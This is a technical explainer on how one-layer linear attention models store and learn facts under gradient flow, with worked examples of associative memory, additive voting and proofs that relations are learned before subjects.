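# Factual recall in linear attention models: what gradient flow analysis shows about memorisation

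## Facts, attention and gradient flow: the background

Factual recall is a language model's ability to answer a question from information stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, when the prompt does not contain the answer. In an example from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024), large models answer "1732" when asked what year George Washington was born. Such a fact has a subject (George Washington), a relation (year of birth) and an answer (1732).

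Researchers find it hard to trace how training stores facts in the weights of a full-sized model, so theorists study models small enough to solve on paper. Nichani and colleagues studied a single layer of attention, which a language model uses to combine the words of a prompt. They removed the softmax, a normalising step that makes the equations much harder. They proved that when subjects far outnumber relations, this model first learns what kind of answer each relation requires, and only later which answer goes with which subject. For a while during training, when asked for the capital of France, it names a capital more or less at random.

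### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of d numbers. The simplest embeddings are one-hot: each token's vector has a single 1, in its own position, and zeros elsewhere. These vectors are orthogonal (the inner product of any two is zero), but they need as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Random vectors can use fewer dimensions, but the inner product of two of them is typically of order 1/√d rather than zero.

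The later layers turn the embeddings of the prompt into one output vector. Each candidate token's score is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For a single example, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next; the model's overall loss is the average over examples. If there are 32 possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/32, the loss is log 32, about 3.47. Nichani and colleagues' small experiment, with four relations and eight possible answers to each, starts from this value. If the model has narrowed the choice to the right eight answers but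 gives them equal probability, the loss is log 8, about 2.08. If it gives the right answer a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

Cross-entropy heavily penalises unfounded confidence. Suppose a model has the right eight candidates but no information about which is correct, and it puts 0.9 on one and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other seven. If all eight are equally likely to be right, its average loss is about 3.73, which is worse than a uniform guess over all 32 answers. The loss is lowest when each candidate gets 1/8. A model that has learned about relations but not yet about subjects therefore minimises its loss by spreading its probability evenly over all the answers that fit the relation.

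### Recall from the weights and recall from the prompt

A model can also find an answer in the prompt. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) separated the two sources of knowledge with artificial text in which some word pairs were the same in every sequence and others changed between sequences. The model can store the fixed pairs in its weights, but for the changing ones it has to look back to what followed the same token earlier in the sequence. Their two-layer model learned the fixed pairs first and developed the mechanism for looking back more slowly.

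Most of the theory of linear attention is about learning from the prompt. The standard task is in-context regression, where the prompt lists several inputs x with their outputs y, all produced by one hidden linear rule, and ends with an x whose y is missing. Every prompt has a new rule, so the weights must hold a procedure for working out the rule rather than any particular rule. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient flow finds an optimal solution to this task from suitably small initial weights, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, followed the path of training in more detail. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) is also about learning from the prompt, despite the word "recall" in its title. It studies one-layer linear transformers that generalise to output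 tokens absent from their training, which a store of learned facts could not do.

The two kinds of recall often work together. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The first two pairs show that the relation is nationality, but the fact that Curie was Polish has to come from the weights. Their proof covers how attention learns to use facts already stored in a block of weights that they built by hand and froze. Nichani, Lee and Bietti studied how the facts get into the weights.

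### Attention with and without the softmax

For a prompt of L tokens with embeddings x₁, …, x_L, attention computes the output at the last position from all L embeddings. The attention weights, a matrix W_KQ that combines the key and query matrices, give token k the score x_kᵀ W_KQ x_L. The value weights, a matrix W_OV, map the token's embedding to a contribution W_OV x_k to the output, and so determine which answers the token supports.

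In ordinary attention a softmax converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is an average of the contributions with those shares. Linear attention, in the form that theorists use, multiplies each contribution by the raw score:

output = Σ_k (x_kᵀ W_KQ x_L) · W_OV x_k

For three tokens with scores 1, 0 and −1, ordinary attention uses a softmax to mix their contributions in the proportions 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Linear attention adds the first contribution, leaves out the second and subtracts the third. Under the softmax, raising one token's score also lowers the weight of every other token. Linear attention has no softmax, so each token's weight depends only on its own score, which makes the training equations far easier to handle.

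Despite its name, a linear attention model is still partly nonlinear. The output is linear in either matrix when the other stays fixed, but training changes both, and doubling both quadruples the output. Linear attention also removes only the softmax inside the attention layer and keeps the one that turns the final scores into probabilities.

Engineers, by contrast, turned to linear attention to reduce computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that without the softmax one can reorder the multiplications and keep a running sum of fixed size, updating it as each token arrives. Their models produced very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than ordinary transformers. Unlike the theorists' formula, these models include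 a normalising denominator and a function that keeps the scores positive. Later members of this family include Kimi Linear and MiniMax-01, which *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites. The running sum is a memory of the current prompt, and *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) describes its contents as "transient". Facts learned in training are stored in the matrices that produce the sum.

Early evidence suggests that linear attention is a fair stand-in for ordinary attention, but that evidence is limited. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) trained three-layer linear transformers on in-context regression with five-dimensional inputs. They found several peculiarities of full transformer training, including the clear advantage of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for each weight, over ordinary stochastic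 gradient descent. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates the training of softmax attention on a similar task to that of linear attention when prompts are long enough. Both results are about regression from the prompt, and the second relies on long prompts, whereas a factual question such as "capital of France" is short. Neither result settles whether linear attention is a safe simplification for studying factual recall.

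### Storing pairs in a matrix

A matrix can hold associations between vectors, and two pairs are enough to see how. Let the input vectors be France = (0.6, 0.8) and Japan = (0.8, −0.6), which have length one and are orthogonal. Let the output vectors be Paris = (1, 0) and Tokyo = (0, 1). The outer product of an output and an input is the table of all products of their entries, with one row for each entry of the output:

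- Paris with France gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0).
- Tokyo with Japan gives the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6).

The memory W is the sum of the two, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). We read it by multiplying it by an input. For France, the first entry of the result is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, giving (1, 0), the vector for Paris. The Tokyo pair contributes nothing because its input is orthogonal to the France vector.

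If we move Japan to (1, 0), its inner product with France is 0.6. When we store the pairs again from scratch, reading with France returns (1, 0.6). Paris still has the higher score, at 1, but Tokyo now scores 0.6. This interference accumulates as we add more pairs with overlapping inputs, which limits how many facts a matrix of a given size can return correctly.

Karl Steinbuch proposed an associative memory, the Lernmatrix, in 1961, as The Gradient's *Don't Forget About Associative Memories* recounts. Kohonen (1972) introduced the version with summed products in *Correlation Matrix Memories*. He showed that recall is perfect when the inputs are orthogonal and of equal length, and he called the interference between other inputs crosstalk. Anderson (1972) derived a similar scheme from a model of neurons in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*. Half a century later, Bietti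 and colleagues applied the idea to the weight matrices of a transformer, treating each matrix as a weighted sum of outer products of embeddings.

They also showed why training should produce matrices of this form. Suppose a single matrix between fixed input and output embeddings is trained with cross-entropy loss. For an example with the input France and the answer Paris, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the Paris–France outer product, in proportion to one minus the probability the model currently gives Paris. The same step subtracts the outer product of each wrong answer with France, in proportion to that answer's probability. If the model starts with a uniform guess over 32 answers, the first step raises the weight on Paris by 31/32 of the step size and lowers the weight on each other answer by 1/32 of it. The updates shrink as the model gives Paris a higher probability.

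With a single matrix, the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best value. Linear attention does not have this guarantee, because the attention weights multiply the value weights and the size of each affects how fast the other changes. To find out what such a model learns first, we have to follow its weights during training.

### Gradient flow

Gradient descent updates the weights in steps, each equal to the negative gradient of the loss multiplied by a chosen step size. Gradient flow is the limit of this process as the step size goes to zero. Training then follows a differential equation in which the weights' rate of change equals the negative gradient.

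Consider a single weight w with the loss ½(w − 2)², so that the best value is 2, and start it at 0. The slope is w − 2, and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = 2 − w, with the solution w(t) = 2 − 2e^(−t).

Under gradient flow, the weight reaches about 1.264 at time 1. Gradient descent comes closer to this value with smaller steps, reaching 1.303 after ten steps of size 0.1 and 1.268 after a hundred steps of size 0.01.

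By this formula, the error 2e^(−t) falls to one per cent of its initial value when t = log 100, about 4.6. If the loss were a hundred times flatter, 0.005(w − 2)², the same accuracy would take until t = 460. A model with both kinds of weight would learn the first long before the second, even if it trained both from the start. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, found an exact solution of this kind for linear attention on in-context regression. They fixed the value weights, which made the prediction linear in the remaining trainable parameters. The training path then splits into independent directions, each approaching its final value exponentially at its own rate.

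When both matrices are trained, the equations rarely separate this neatly, but gradient flow also has conserved quantities that simplify the analysis. Suppose the loss depends only on the product of two weights, u and v, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to that product. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu, so u² − v² stays constant. Its initial value and one weight therefore determine the size of the other weight, which reduces two equations to one. A discrete step of size η instead multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², so a proof about discrete training has to track that error at every step. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on a conservation law of this type for linear attention trained from small initial weights, where the dynamics separate into scalar equations.

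Gradient flow is convenient, but it leaves out several features of real training. One is instability. In the example above, steps of size 2.5 would send the weight from 0 to 5, then to −2.5, then to 8.75, with the swings growing without limit, whereas gradient flow can never overshoot. Another is momentum, the running average of recent slopes that practical optimisers often follow. Li, Di and colleagues (2026) explain in *Muon Learns Facts Better* why momentum makes no difference in the limit. As the step size shrinks, the slopes in the average all come from nearly the same point, so the average becomes the current slope.

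Real training also adds noise, because it estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, while plain gradient flow uses the exact slope. Bai and Huang add noise as a separate random term when they calculate where training settles in the long run. Leaving noise out may matter more than usual for transformers, because other researchers had found the noise in full models to be heavy-tailed, with occasional very large errors, and Ahn and colleagues then found the same in their small linear ones. But noise does not explain everything that sets transformer training apart. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Adam kept its advantage over gradient descent even when every step used the whole training set, which eliminates sampling noise.

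## The task, the model and how it stores a fact

Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which the model has to find a question among irrelevant tokens and answer it using facts stored in its weights. They kept the task and the model simple enough that one can write down every stored fact by hand.

### The task

The task begins with a fixed table of facts that gives exactly one correct answer for each combination of S subjects and R relations. With three countries and the relations "capital" and "president", the table has six entries. The relation "city" would not fit, because Paris and Toulouse would both be correct answers for France. Every subject, relation and answer is a single token, whereas in real text a name such as George Washington is more than one.

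Each training example consists of a prompt of L tokens and the answer that should follow it. The recipe is:

1. Pick a subject and a relation at random.
2. Pick two different positions among the first L − 1, and put the subject in one and the relation in the other.
3. Fill the rest of the first L − 1 positions with random noise tokens, which have no connection with the answer.
4. Put a special end token in position L.
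5. Look up the answer in the table and make it the target, token L + 1.

Suppose L is 8 and the noise tokens are "the", "of", "tree" and "blue". One prompt might be "blue France of tree capital of the", followed by the end token, with Paris as the target. The subject and relation can appear in either order, so they can take 7 × 6 = 42 arrangements. The noise can fill the other five positions in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, so this one fact appears in 43,008 different prompts.

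Li and colleagues, who use the same task, explain that a simple classifier could easily learn bare triplets of subject, relation and answer, but real sentences surround a fact with other words. The noise makes the model learn which tokens matter as well as what the table contains.

Nichani and colleagues assume that no answer in the table belongs to two different relations. "Capital" and "president" meet this condition because no city is a president, but "capital" and "largest city" don't, because Paris is an answer to both. Subjects can still share an answer within one relation, as France and Finland share the euro under "currency". D is the size of the largest answer set for any relation. The small experiment with eight possible answers to each relation had 16 subjects, so an answer belonged to two subjects on average. Li and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every subject–relation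 pair has its own answer, so D equals S and there are S × R answers in total.

### The model as a sum over tokens

The model is one layer of linear attention. If the rows of a matrix X are the embeddings of the L tokens in the prompt, the weighted sum that gives its output takes the compact form

F(X) = W_OV Xᵀ X W_KQ x_L.

Here X W_KQ x_L is the list of L attention scores. The final softmax covers only the answer tokens, so the model doesn't have to learn to rule out other tokens, such as "tree", when the answer is a capital.

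Because the last token is always the end token, the formula becomes much simpler. For each token z, the attention weights matter only through one number, W_KQ(z), which is the score z receives when the end token is last. For each token z and answer a, the value weights also matter only through one number, W_OV(a, z), which is the support z gives to a. If the prompt consists of tokens z₁, …, z_L, then

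score of a = Σ_k W_KQ(z_k) · W_OV(a, z_k).

With one-hot embeddings, each of these numbers is a separate matrix entry, so training can change one without changing the others. If the embeddings overlap, the sum has the same form, but one matrix entry affects the numbers of many tokens.

With three countries, two relations, six answers, four noise tokens and the end token, the vocabulary has 16 tokens. Each of the model's two matrices therefore has 256 entries, 512 in all. Answers never appear in prompts, so only the other ten tokens matter there, and each needs one attention weight and six value weights. These 70 numbers determine the model's prediction for every possible prompt.

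The product W_KQ(z) · W_OV(a, z) is the amount that token z adds to the score of answer a. It depends only on z and a, so France adds the same amount to the score of Paris whether the question is about the capital or the president. Softmax attention does not have this property, because each token's weight also depends on the other tokens in the prompt. The score is the sum of these amounts, so shuffling the prompt does not change it. Li and colleagues give their model no information about word order, since the answer does not depend on it.

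Votes can be negative, and only the differences between a token's votes affect the prediction. If "tree" adds 3 to the score of every answer, the final softmax returns the same probabilities as before. The model can therefore neutralise a noise token either by giving it an attention weight of zero or by giving it equal votes for all answers. Different weights can also produce the same votes. Doubling a token's attention weight and halving its value weights gives the same predictions, although the two versions would then learn at different speeds.

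### Storage by intersecting votes

Take France, Finland and Ghana, with their capitals Paris, Helsinki and Accra and their presidents Macron, Stubb and Mahama. Give every country and relation an attention weight of 1, and give the noise tokens and the end token 0. Then set the value weights so that each country has a vote of 1 for everything true of it, and each relation has a vote of 1 for every answer of its kind. All other votes are zero. A prompt containing "France" and "capital" produces these scores:

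| Answer | Vote from "France" | Vote from "capital" | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.421 |
| Helsinki | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.155 |
| Accra | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.155 |
| Macron | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.155 |
| Stubb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Mahama | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |

Only Paris gets votes from both "France" and "capital". If the prompt contains "president" instead of "capital", the votes from "France" don't change, but the other three go to the presidents, so Macron gets the most votes.

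This works for any table in which the relations have disjoint answer sets. Suppose an answer gets a vote from both the subject and the relation. The subject's vote means that the answer is true of the subject under some relation, and the relation's vote means that it is an answer to the relation in the prompt. Since no answer belongs to two relations, these must be the same relation, so the answer is correct. The votes can also differ in size, because the correct answer's total is higher than either vote alone as long as both are positive.

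The model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France in the overlap between the value weights for France and those for "capital", not in any single part. The weights for France support both Paris and Macron, and those for "capital" support all three cities, so only Paris has support from both. As an associative memory, W_OV stores France with the sum of the vectors for Paris and Macron, and "capital" with the sum of the vectors for the three cities. W_KQ is also an associative memory, but it has a single input, the end token, which it stores with the sum of all the subject and relation vectors. For the six facts, the value weights hold 12 input-answer pairs, six for the countries and six for the relations. A larger table with S subjects, R relations and D possible answers to each relation needs at most S × R + R × D pairs, which is little more than one per fact when S is much larger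 than D.

The model can rank the correct answer first without giving it a high probability. With votes of size 1, Paris ranks first but has a probability of only 0.421. Multiplying all the votes by five raises this to 0.98. The probability never reaches 1 at any finite vote size, so the weights have to keep growing for the loss to approach zero.

The probability of Paris, 0.421, is also the product of the combined probability of the two French answers, 0.576, and the combined probability of the three capitals, 0.731. Li and colleagues prove that the prediction splits in this way into a subject part and a relation part for their version of the task, so they can time the learning of each part separately. If France had no votes, the subject part would be a one-in-three guess and the three capitals would tie. Training passes close to this state because the relation's votes grow first.

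The scheme also works with softmax attention. In a separate result about what a model can store, Nichani and colleagues build the same votes into a softmax transformer with many attention heads, copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. Each head handles a group of subjects or a group of relations. Under the softmax, a head must distribute its full weight even when none of its tokens are in the prompt, so Nichani and colleagues direct that weight to the end token, which contributes nothing to the output. The embeddings overlap, so the votes are only approximately 1 or 0, but the proof keeps each within 1/5 of its intended value. The correct answer then scores at least 4/5 + 4/5 = 8/5, and any other answer at most 6/5 + 1/5 = 7/5.

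This second result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, because Nichani and colleagues constructed the weights by hand. Interpretability research gives some reason to think real models do something related. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports an "additive motif" in language models, in which several mechanisms, each insufficient alone, add up to the correct answer.

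### What additive votes cannot store

Additive voting has a limit, which one can derive from the sum in a few lines. Argentina beat West Germany in the 1986 football World Cup final and lost to them in the 1990 final. Let the two tournaments be the subjects and "champion" and "runner-up" the relations. Argentina is then the answer to 1986 with "champion" and 1990 with "runner-up", and West Germany is the answer to the other two questions.

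For each token z, let M(z) be its vote for Argentina minus its vote for West Germany. Use the same noise tokens in all four prompts, and let c be the combined difference from the noise and the end token. To answer all four questions correctly, the model needs

- M(1986) + M(champion) + c > 0
- M(1990) + M(runner-up) + c > 0
- M(1986) + M(runner-up) + c < 0
- M(1990) + M(champion) + c < 0

Adding the first two lines shows that M(1986) + M(1990) + M(champion) + M(runner-up) + 2c is greater than zero. Adding the last two shows that the same quantity is less than zero. No choice of votes can satisfy both. This crossed pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). If the four questions are equally common, the model does best by giving each team a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, about 0.69. More heads of linear attention would not help, because their votes would be added to the same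 sum.

This case can't occur if the relations' answer sets are disjoint, because Argentina and West Germany would each have to be an answer to both relations. The convergence proof by Nichani and colleagues uses this assumption to ensure that any wrong answer is missing from the subject's set or the relation's set.

However, the assumption is stronger than necessary. "Capital" and "largest city" share the answer Paris, yet a model can store both relations for France and Nigeria. Nigeria has votes for Abuja and Lagos, France has one for Paris, "capital" has votes for Paris and Abuja, and "largest city" has votes for Paris and Lagos. Each of the four questions has only one answer with two votes. Shared answers are a problem for additive voting only when they cross as the World Cup finals do, or form a longer pattern that leads to the same contradiction.

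An ordinary transformer can handle the crossed case because softmax attention lets one token take attention away from another. Suppose one head gives almost all its attention to the token "1990" whenever it is present, and that token contributes nothing to the output. When "1990" is absent, the head attends to the relation, so "champion" supports Argentina and "runner-up" supports West Germany. A second head works the same way, with "1986" as the blocking token and the two teams swapped. Together the two heads answer all four questions.

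Even linear attention could get both answers right if the relation replaced the end token at the end of the prompt. The attention weight on "1986" could then be positive after "champion" and negative after "runner-up", which would switch that token's contribution from supporting Argentina to supporting West Germany. The limit therefore comes from combining linear attention with a last token that is the same in every prompt.

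Elhage and colleagues (2021) found a milder form of the same weakness in trained one-layer softmax transformers. In these models the attention weight depends on an earlier word and the current word, while the value weight depends on the earlier word and the predicted one. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The words "in" and "at" can turn the contribution of "keep" up or down, but they cannot change whether it favours "mind" or "bay", just as France supports Paris and Macron together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors, but thought they were probably worth accepting for what the head gets right.

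### What the model leaves out

Besides the softmax inside attention, Nichani and colleagues drop several parts of a real transformer when they analyse training.

- The model has one attention head. In a softmax transformer, separate heads can focus on different tokens, as the World Cup example shows. The loss is smaller here, since a single head of linear attention can already represent any table of votes when the last token is fixed.
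- Each pair of matrices is merged into one. Real transformers keep the key and query matrices apart, and likewise the output and value matrices, and they usually make them narrow, which limits what their product can express. The separation can also change what training finds. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) compares the two designs in one-layer linear attention. The training data included facts about every subject, but the implications of those facts only for some. The model with separate output and value matrices inferred the missing implications, even when the matrices were narrow, while the merged model did not. The merged form is therefore a reasonable choice for studying memorisation, but a poor guide to what a model infers from the facts it has memorised.
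- The embeddings are one-hot and stay fixed. This removes interference between stored facts, and it removes similarity too: nothing the model learns about France carries over to Belgium. It also makes the matrices enormous. For the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Elhage and colleagues used, the value weights alone would have 2.5 billion entries.
- The model has no MLP, the small neural network that follows attention in each layer of a transformer. An MLP receives the subject and relation together and can respond to the combination, so it can store crossed facts that additive votes cannot.
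- Word order has no effect. This costs nothing in the artificial task, but such a model could not tell "Argentina beat West Germany" from "West Germany beat Argentina". Trained transformers do use position. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that depended mainly on it, including one that attended to either the present word or the one before.
- Training data is unlimited. Gradient flow follows the exact average loss over all possible prompts, so the model cannot latch onto an accidental link between a noise token and an answer, as it might in a finite sample. It also meets every fact during training. In the proof about learning order, all facts are equally common as well, whereas real text mentions some facts constantly and others hardly ever.

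Restoring some of these parts usually means simplifying something else. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies a similar task with softmax attention and fewer embedding dimensions than tokens, and one version of its model includes an MLP. But in that task the answer depends on a single informative token, marked by an extra vector. Because there is no separate subject and relation, the model can't learn the two parts of a fact in sequence.

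## Proof that the model learns the relation first

Nichani and colleagues also proved that gradient flow eventually brings the loss to zero, so the model ends up answering every question correctly. This proof and the one about the order of learning both start from the equations for how each token's weights change.

### The equations of training

Suppose the value weight from "France" to Paris rises by a small amount. In any prompt that contains "France", the score of Paris then rises by that amount times the attention weight of "France". As in a memory with a single matrix, the effect on the loss depends on how far the model's probability for Paris is from 1 (if Paris is right) or 0 (if it is wrong). Averaging this gap over all prompts gives an error signal for each token z and answer a:

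G(a, z) = average of C(z) · (1[a is correct] − p(a))

Here C(z) is the number of times z occurs in the prompt, 1[a is correct] is 1 when a is the right answer and 0 otherwise, and p(a) is the model's current probability for a. The two gradients that Nichani and colleagues derive are this signal multiplied by weights, with a minus sign. Under gradient flow the minus sign cancels:

dW_OV(a, z)/dt = W_KQ(z) · G(a, z)

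dW_KQ(z)/dt = Σ_a W_OV(a, z) · G(a, z)

Take the table of three countries with their capitals and presidents, and let the model start by giving each of the six answers a probability of 1/6. The error signals are then easy to work out:

- Half of all prompts contain "capital", and each city is correct in a third of those. The signal from "capital" to each city is 1/2 × (1/3 − 1/6) = 1/12, and to each president it is −1/12.
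- A third of all prompts contain "France", and Paris is correct in half of those. The signal from "France" to Paris is 1/3 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1/9. Macron gets the same, and the other four answers get −1/18.
- Prompts that contain "tree" ask all six questions equally often. Each answer is correct a sixth of the time, which matches the prediction, so the signal is zero.

In each equation, the signal is multiplied by the other kind of weight, so if a token's attention weight and value weights were all exactly zero, they would never change, however wrong the predictions were. The weights therefore have to start slightly away from zero, and small weights grow slowly at first even when the signal is strong.

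Nichani and colleagues start every value weight at a small positive number α and every attention weight at α√(|A| + 1), where |A| is the total number of answers. With 32 answers, each attention weight is about 5.7 times as large as each value weight. Each token initially adds the same amount to every answer's score, so the model starts by giving all answers equal probability, with a loss of log |A|.

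### Why attention cannot die out

The conservation of u² − v² for a product of two weights has a counterpart here for each token, with the attention weight in place of u and all the token's value weights in place of v:

W_KQ(z)² − Σ_a W_OV(a, z)² stays constant throughout training.

Multiplying the equation for the attention weight by 2W_KQ(z) gives the rate of change of its square. Multiplying each value-weight equation by 2W_OV(a, z) and adding them up gives the rate of change of the sum of the squared value weights. Both rates equal 2W_KQ(z) · Σ_a W_OV(a, z) · G(a, z), so the squared attention weight minus the sum of the squared value weights never changes. Under the chosen starting weights, this difference equals α²(|A| + 1) − |A|α² = α². The square root in the starting weights makes it positive.

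Therefore, W_KQ(z)² always equals α² plus the sum of the squared value weights, so the attention weight has magnitude at least α. Since it starts positive and changes continuously, it can never cross zero and stays at or above α. No token can therefore reach the state in which all its weights are zero and learning stops.

The law also makes a token's attention and votes grow together. Suppose α is 0.01 and the squared value weights of "France" add up to 4. Its attention weight must then be √4.0001, or about 2.00003. The model therefore cannot learn to attend to "France" before it learns what "France" implies, or the other way round. A token with small value weights also has a small attention weight, and its votes are even smaller because they are products of the two.

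A second law is that the sum of a token's value weights never changes. Exactly one answer is correct in each prompt and the probabilities sum to one, so the token's error signals add up to zero over all answers. Any value weight that the right answers gain therefore comes from the others. Since all the value weights of a token start equal, the two laws together give a stronger lower bound on the attention weight, which never falls below its starting value. This holds for any positive starting value, not only α√(|A| + 1), which matters for the experiment below.

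With a finite step size η, the conserved quantity drifts over a fixed stretch of training by an amount roughly proportional to η. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) cites a general result of this kind. It also tracks related quantities in a six-layer character-level language model trained with stochastic gradient descent, alongside a control quantity that is not expected to be conserved.

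### Why the loss reaches zero

The convergence proof shows in five steps that when the gradient is small, the model assigns almost no probability to wrong answers.

1. *The gradient becomes small.* Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The loss starts at log |A| and cannot go below zero, so the gradient cannot stay long forever. For any small ε, its length must drop to ε or less by time (log |A|)/ε² at the latest.

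2. *A small gradient rules out answers that are wrong for the subject.* Accra is never the right answer when the prompt contains "France". The gradient for the value weight from "France" to Accra is therefore the attention weight of "France" times the probability that the model gives Accra, averaged over all prompts with "France" counted in proportion to how common they are. Every term in this average is positive or zero, so nothing can cancel. The attention weight is at least α. If the gradient is tiny, the probability of Accra must be tiny too, for every relation that can appear with "France".

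3. *A small gradient also rules out answers that are wrong for the relation.* The same argument applies to "capital" and Macron, since no president is ever the answer to a question about a capital.

4. *One answer is left.* Because the relations have disjoint answer sets, every wrong answer to "capital of France" is either untrue of France or not a capital. Almost all the probability therefore goes to Paris.

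5. *The loss stays low.* Gradient flow never raises the loss, so once the loss is below a target it remains below it.

To get from "low probability on average" to a low loss, Nichani and colleagues must also rule out any rare prompt on which the model is badly wrong. They do this by counting the prompts that contain a given subject and relation. There are at most L² · N^(L−3) of them, where N is the number of noise tokens, and all are equally common. If the average error is far smaller than one over that number, no single prompt can have a large error.

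This theorem needs only weak assumptions. Each subject–relation pair must appear in training, but some pairs can be much more common than others, and subjects need not outnumber relations. The starting weights can be any size as long as they are in the stated proportion.

But the proof gives no useful estimate of the training time. For 32 answers and 64 equally common facts, with α = 0.00001, a loss below 0.1 requires ε to be about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The time limit in step 1 is then about 6 × 10¹⁹, and the number of prompts increases it further by a factor that grows exponentially with prompt length. The growth rates below suggest that the same model learns its facts by a time in the hundreds.

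### Why relations grow first

At the start of training, the prediction is nearly uniform, and this makes the equations for a relation simple. Let p(r) be the share of prompts that contain relation r, and let p*(a | r) be how often a is the correct answer in those prompts. The error signal is then close to

G(a, r) ≈ p(r) · (p*(a | r) − 1/|A|)

and stays constant for as long as the weights are small. This signal pushes the relation's value weights in one fixed direction, towards the answers that are more common for this relation than a uniform guess would suggest. Let Δ(r) be the distance between the relation's answer distribution and the uniform one, meaning the square root of the sum of squared differences. Let u be the relation's attention weight and v the component of its value weights in the favoured direction. The equations reduce to

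du/dt = λv and dv/dt = λu, with λ = p(r) · Δ(r).

The two numbers u and v each make the other grow. The value weights start equal for all answers, so v starts at zero and the solution is u = u₀ cosh(λt) and v = u₀ sinh(λt), where u₀ is the starting attention weight. After a short time both are close to ½u₀e^(λt), so attention and votes grow exponentially at rate λ.

The same formula applies to subjects. A token's weight grows quickly if the token is common and narrows down the answer a lot. When there are more subjects than relations, each relation is more common than each subject, but a subject usually narrows down the answer further. "France" leaves one possible answer for each relation, while "capital" leaves a city for every country.

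Suppose all facts are equally common and each relation has D equally common answers, with no overlap between relations. A few lines of algebra give

relation's rate ÷ subject's rate = (S/R) · √((R − 1)/(D − 1)).

For the three countries, with two relations and three answers to each, the ratio is 1.5 × √(1/2), or about 1.06, so the two kinds of token would grow almost equally fast and the model would have no distinct relation-only stage. With 195 countries, each with its own capital and president, the ratio is 97.5 × √(1/194), or about 7.

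When weights grow exponentially from tiny starting values, even a modest difference in growth rates produces a large gap. If all weights start near 10⁻⁶ and the relation weights grow at twice the rate of the subject weights, then by the time the relation weights have grown a millionfold, to about 1, the subject weights have grown only a thousandfold, to about 10⁻³. Each vote is a product of two such weights, so a subject's votes are about 10⁻⁶. Starting from smaller weights widens the gap.

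### From a growth rate to a theorem

The growth rates describe only the start of training. To prove that the model comes to predict from the relation alone, Nichani and colleagues have to show that the contributions of the subject and noise tokens stay negligible until the model has finished learning the relations.

The proof uses an upper bound on how fast attention weights can grow. The distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2, and the conserved quantity keeps the length of a token's value weights below its attention weight. A subject's attention weight can therefore grow at a rate of at most 2p(s), where p(s) is the share of prompts that contain the subject. For a noise token, the maximum rate is 2L/N, because each noise token appears on average fewer than L/N times in a prompt. These bounds hold throughout training, whatever the model predicts.

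The rest of the proof follows a relation through three stages.

*Escaping from zero.* While the weights are small, the relation follows the two-variable system above, with a small error that the proof bounds. The relation's weights grow exponentially until they reach a small fixed size.

By then, the relation's votes have lowered the loss by a definite amount. The loss is a convex function of the votes, so they could not shrink back towards zero without undoing that reduction. The proof shows that the votes never shrink back towards zero during the period in question.

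*Reaching the relation-only prediction.* While the prediction differs noticeably from the relation's answer distribution, the loss falls at least at a certain rate. It can fall by at most log |A| in total, so the difference must become small at some point.

The resulting theorem holds when all facts are equally common and there are at least 8R√(2D) subjects and at least 4R√(2D)L noise tokens. For any accuracy ε, there are then a starting scale α and a time T* with two properties. Up to T*, all weights of subject and noise tokens stay below √α. At some moment before T*, for every prompt containing a relation r, the squared differences between the model's probabilities and p*(a | r) add up to at most ε².

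The condition on subjects comes from comparing the two growth rates. When there are at least 2D answers in total, Δ(r) is at least 1/√(2D), and p(r) is 1/R, so a relation grows at a rate of at least 1/(R√(2D)). Let ι be the logarithm of the factor by which the relation's weights have to grow. Escaping from zero takes at most about R√(2D) · ι, and the proof doubles this time to allow for the last stage. A subject grows at a rate of at most 2/S, so in that time it grows by a factor whose logarithm is at most 4R√(2D) · ι/S. With 8R√(2D) subjects, this bound is ι/2, so the subject covers at most half the distance on a logarithmic scale, which gives the bound √α.

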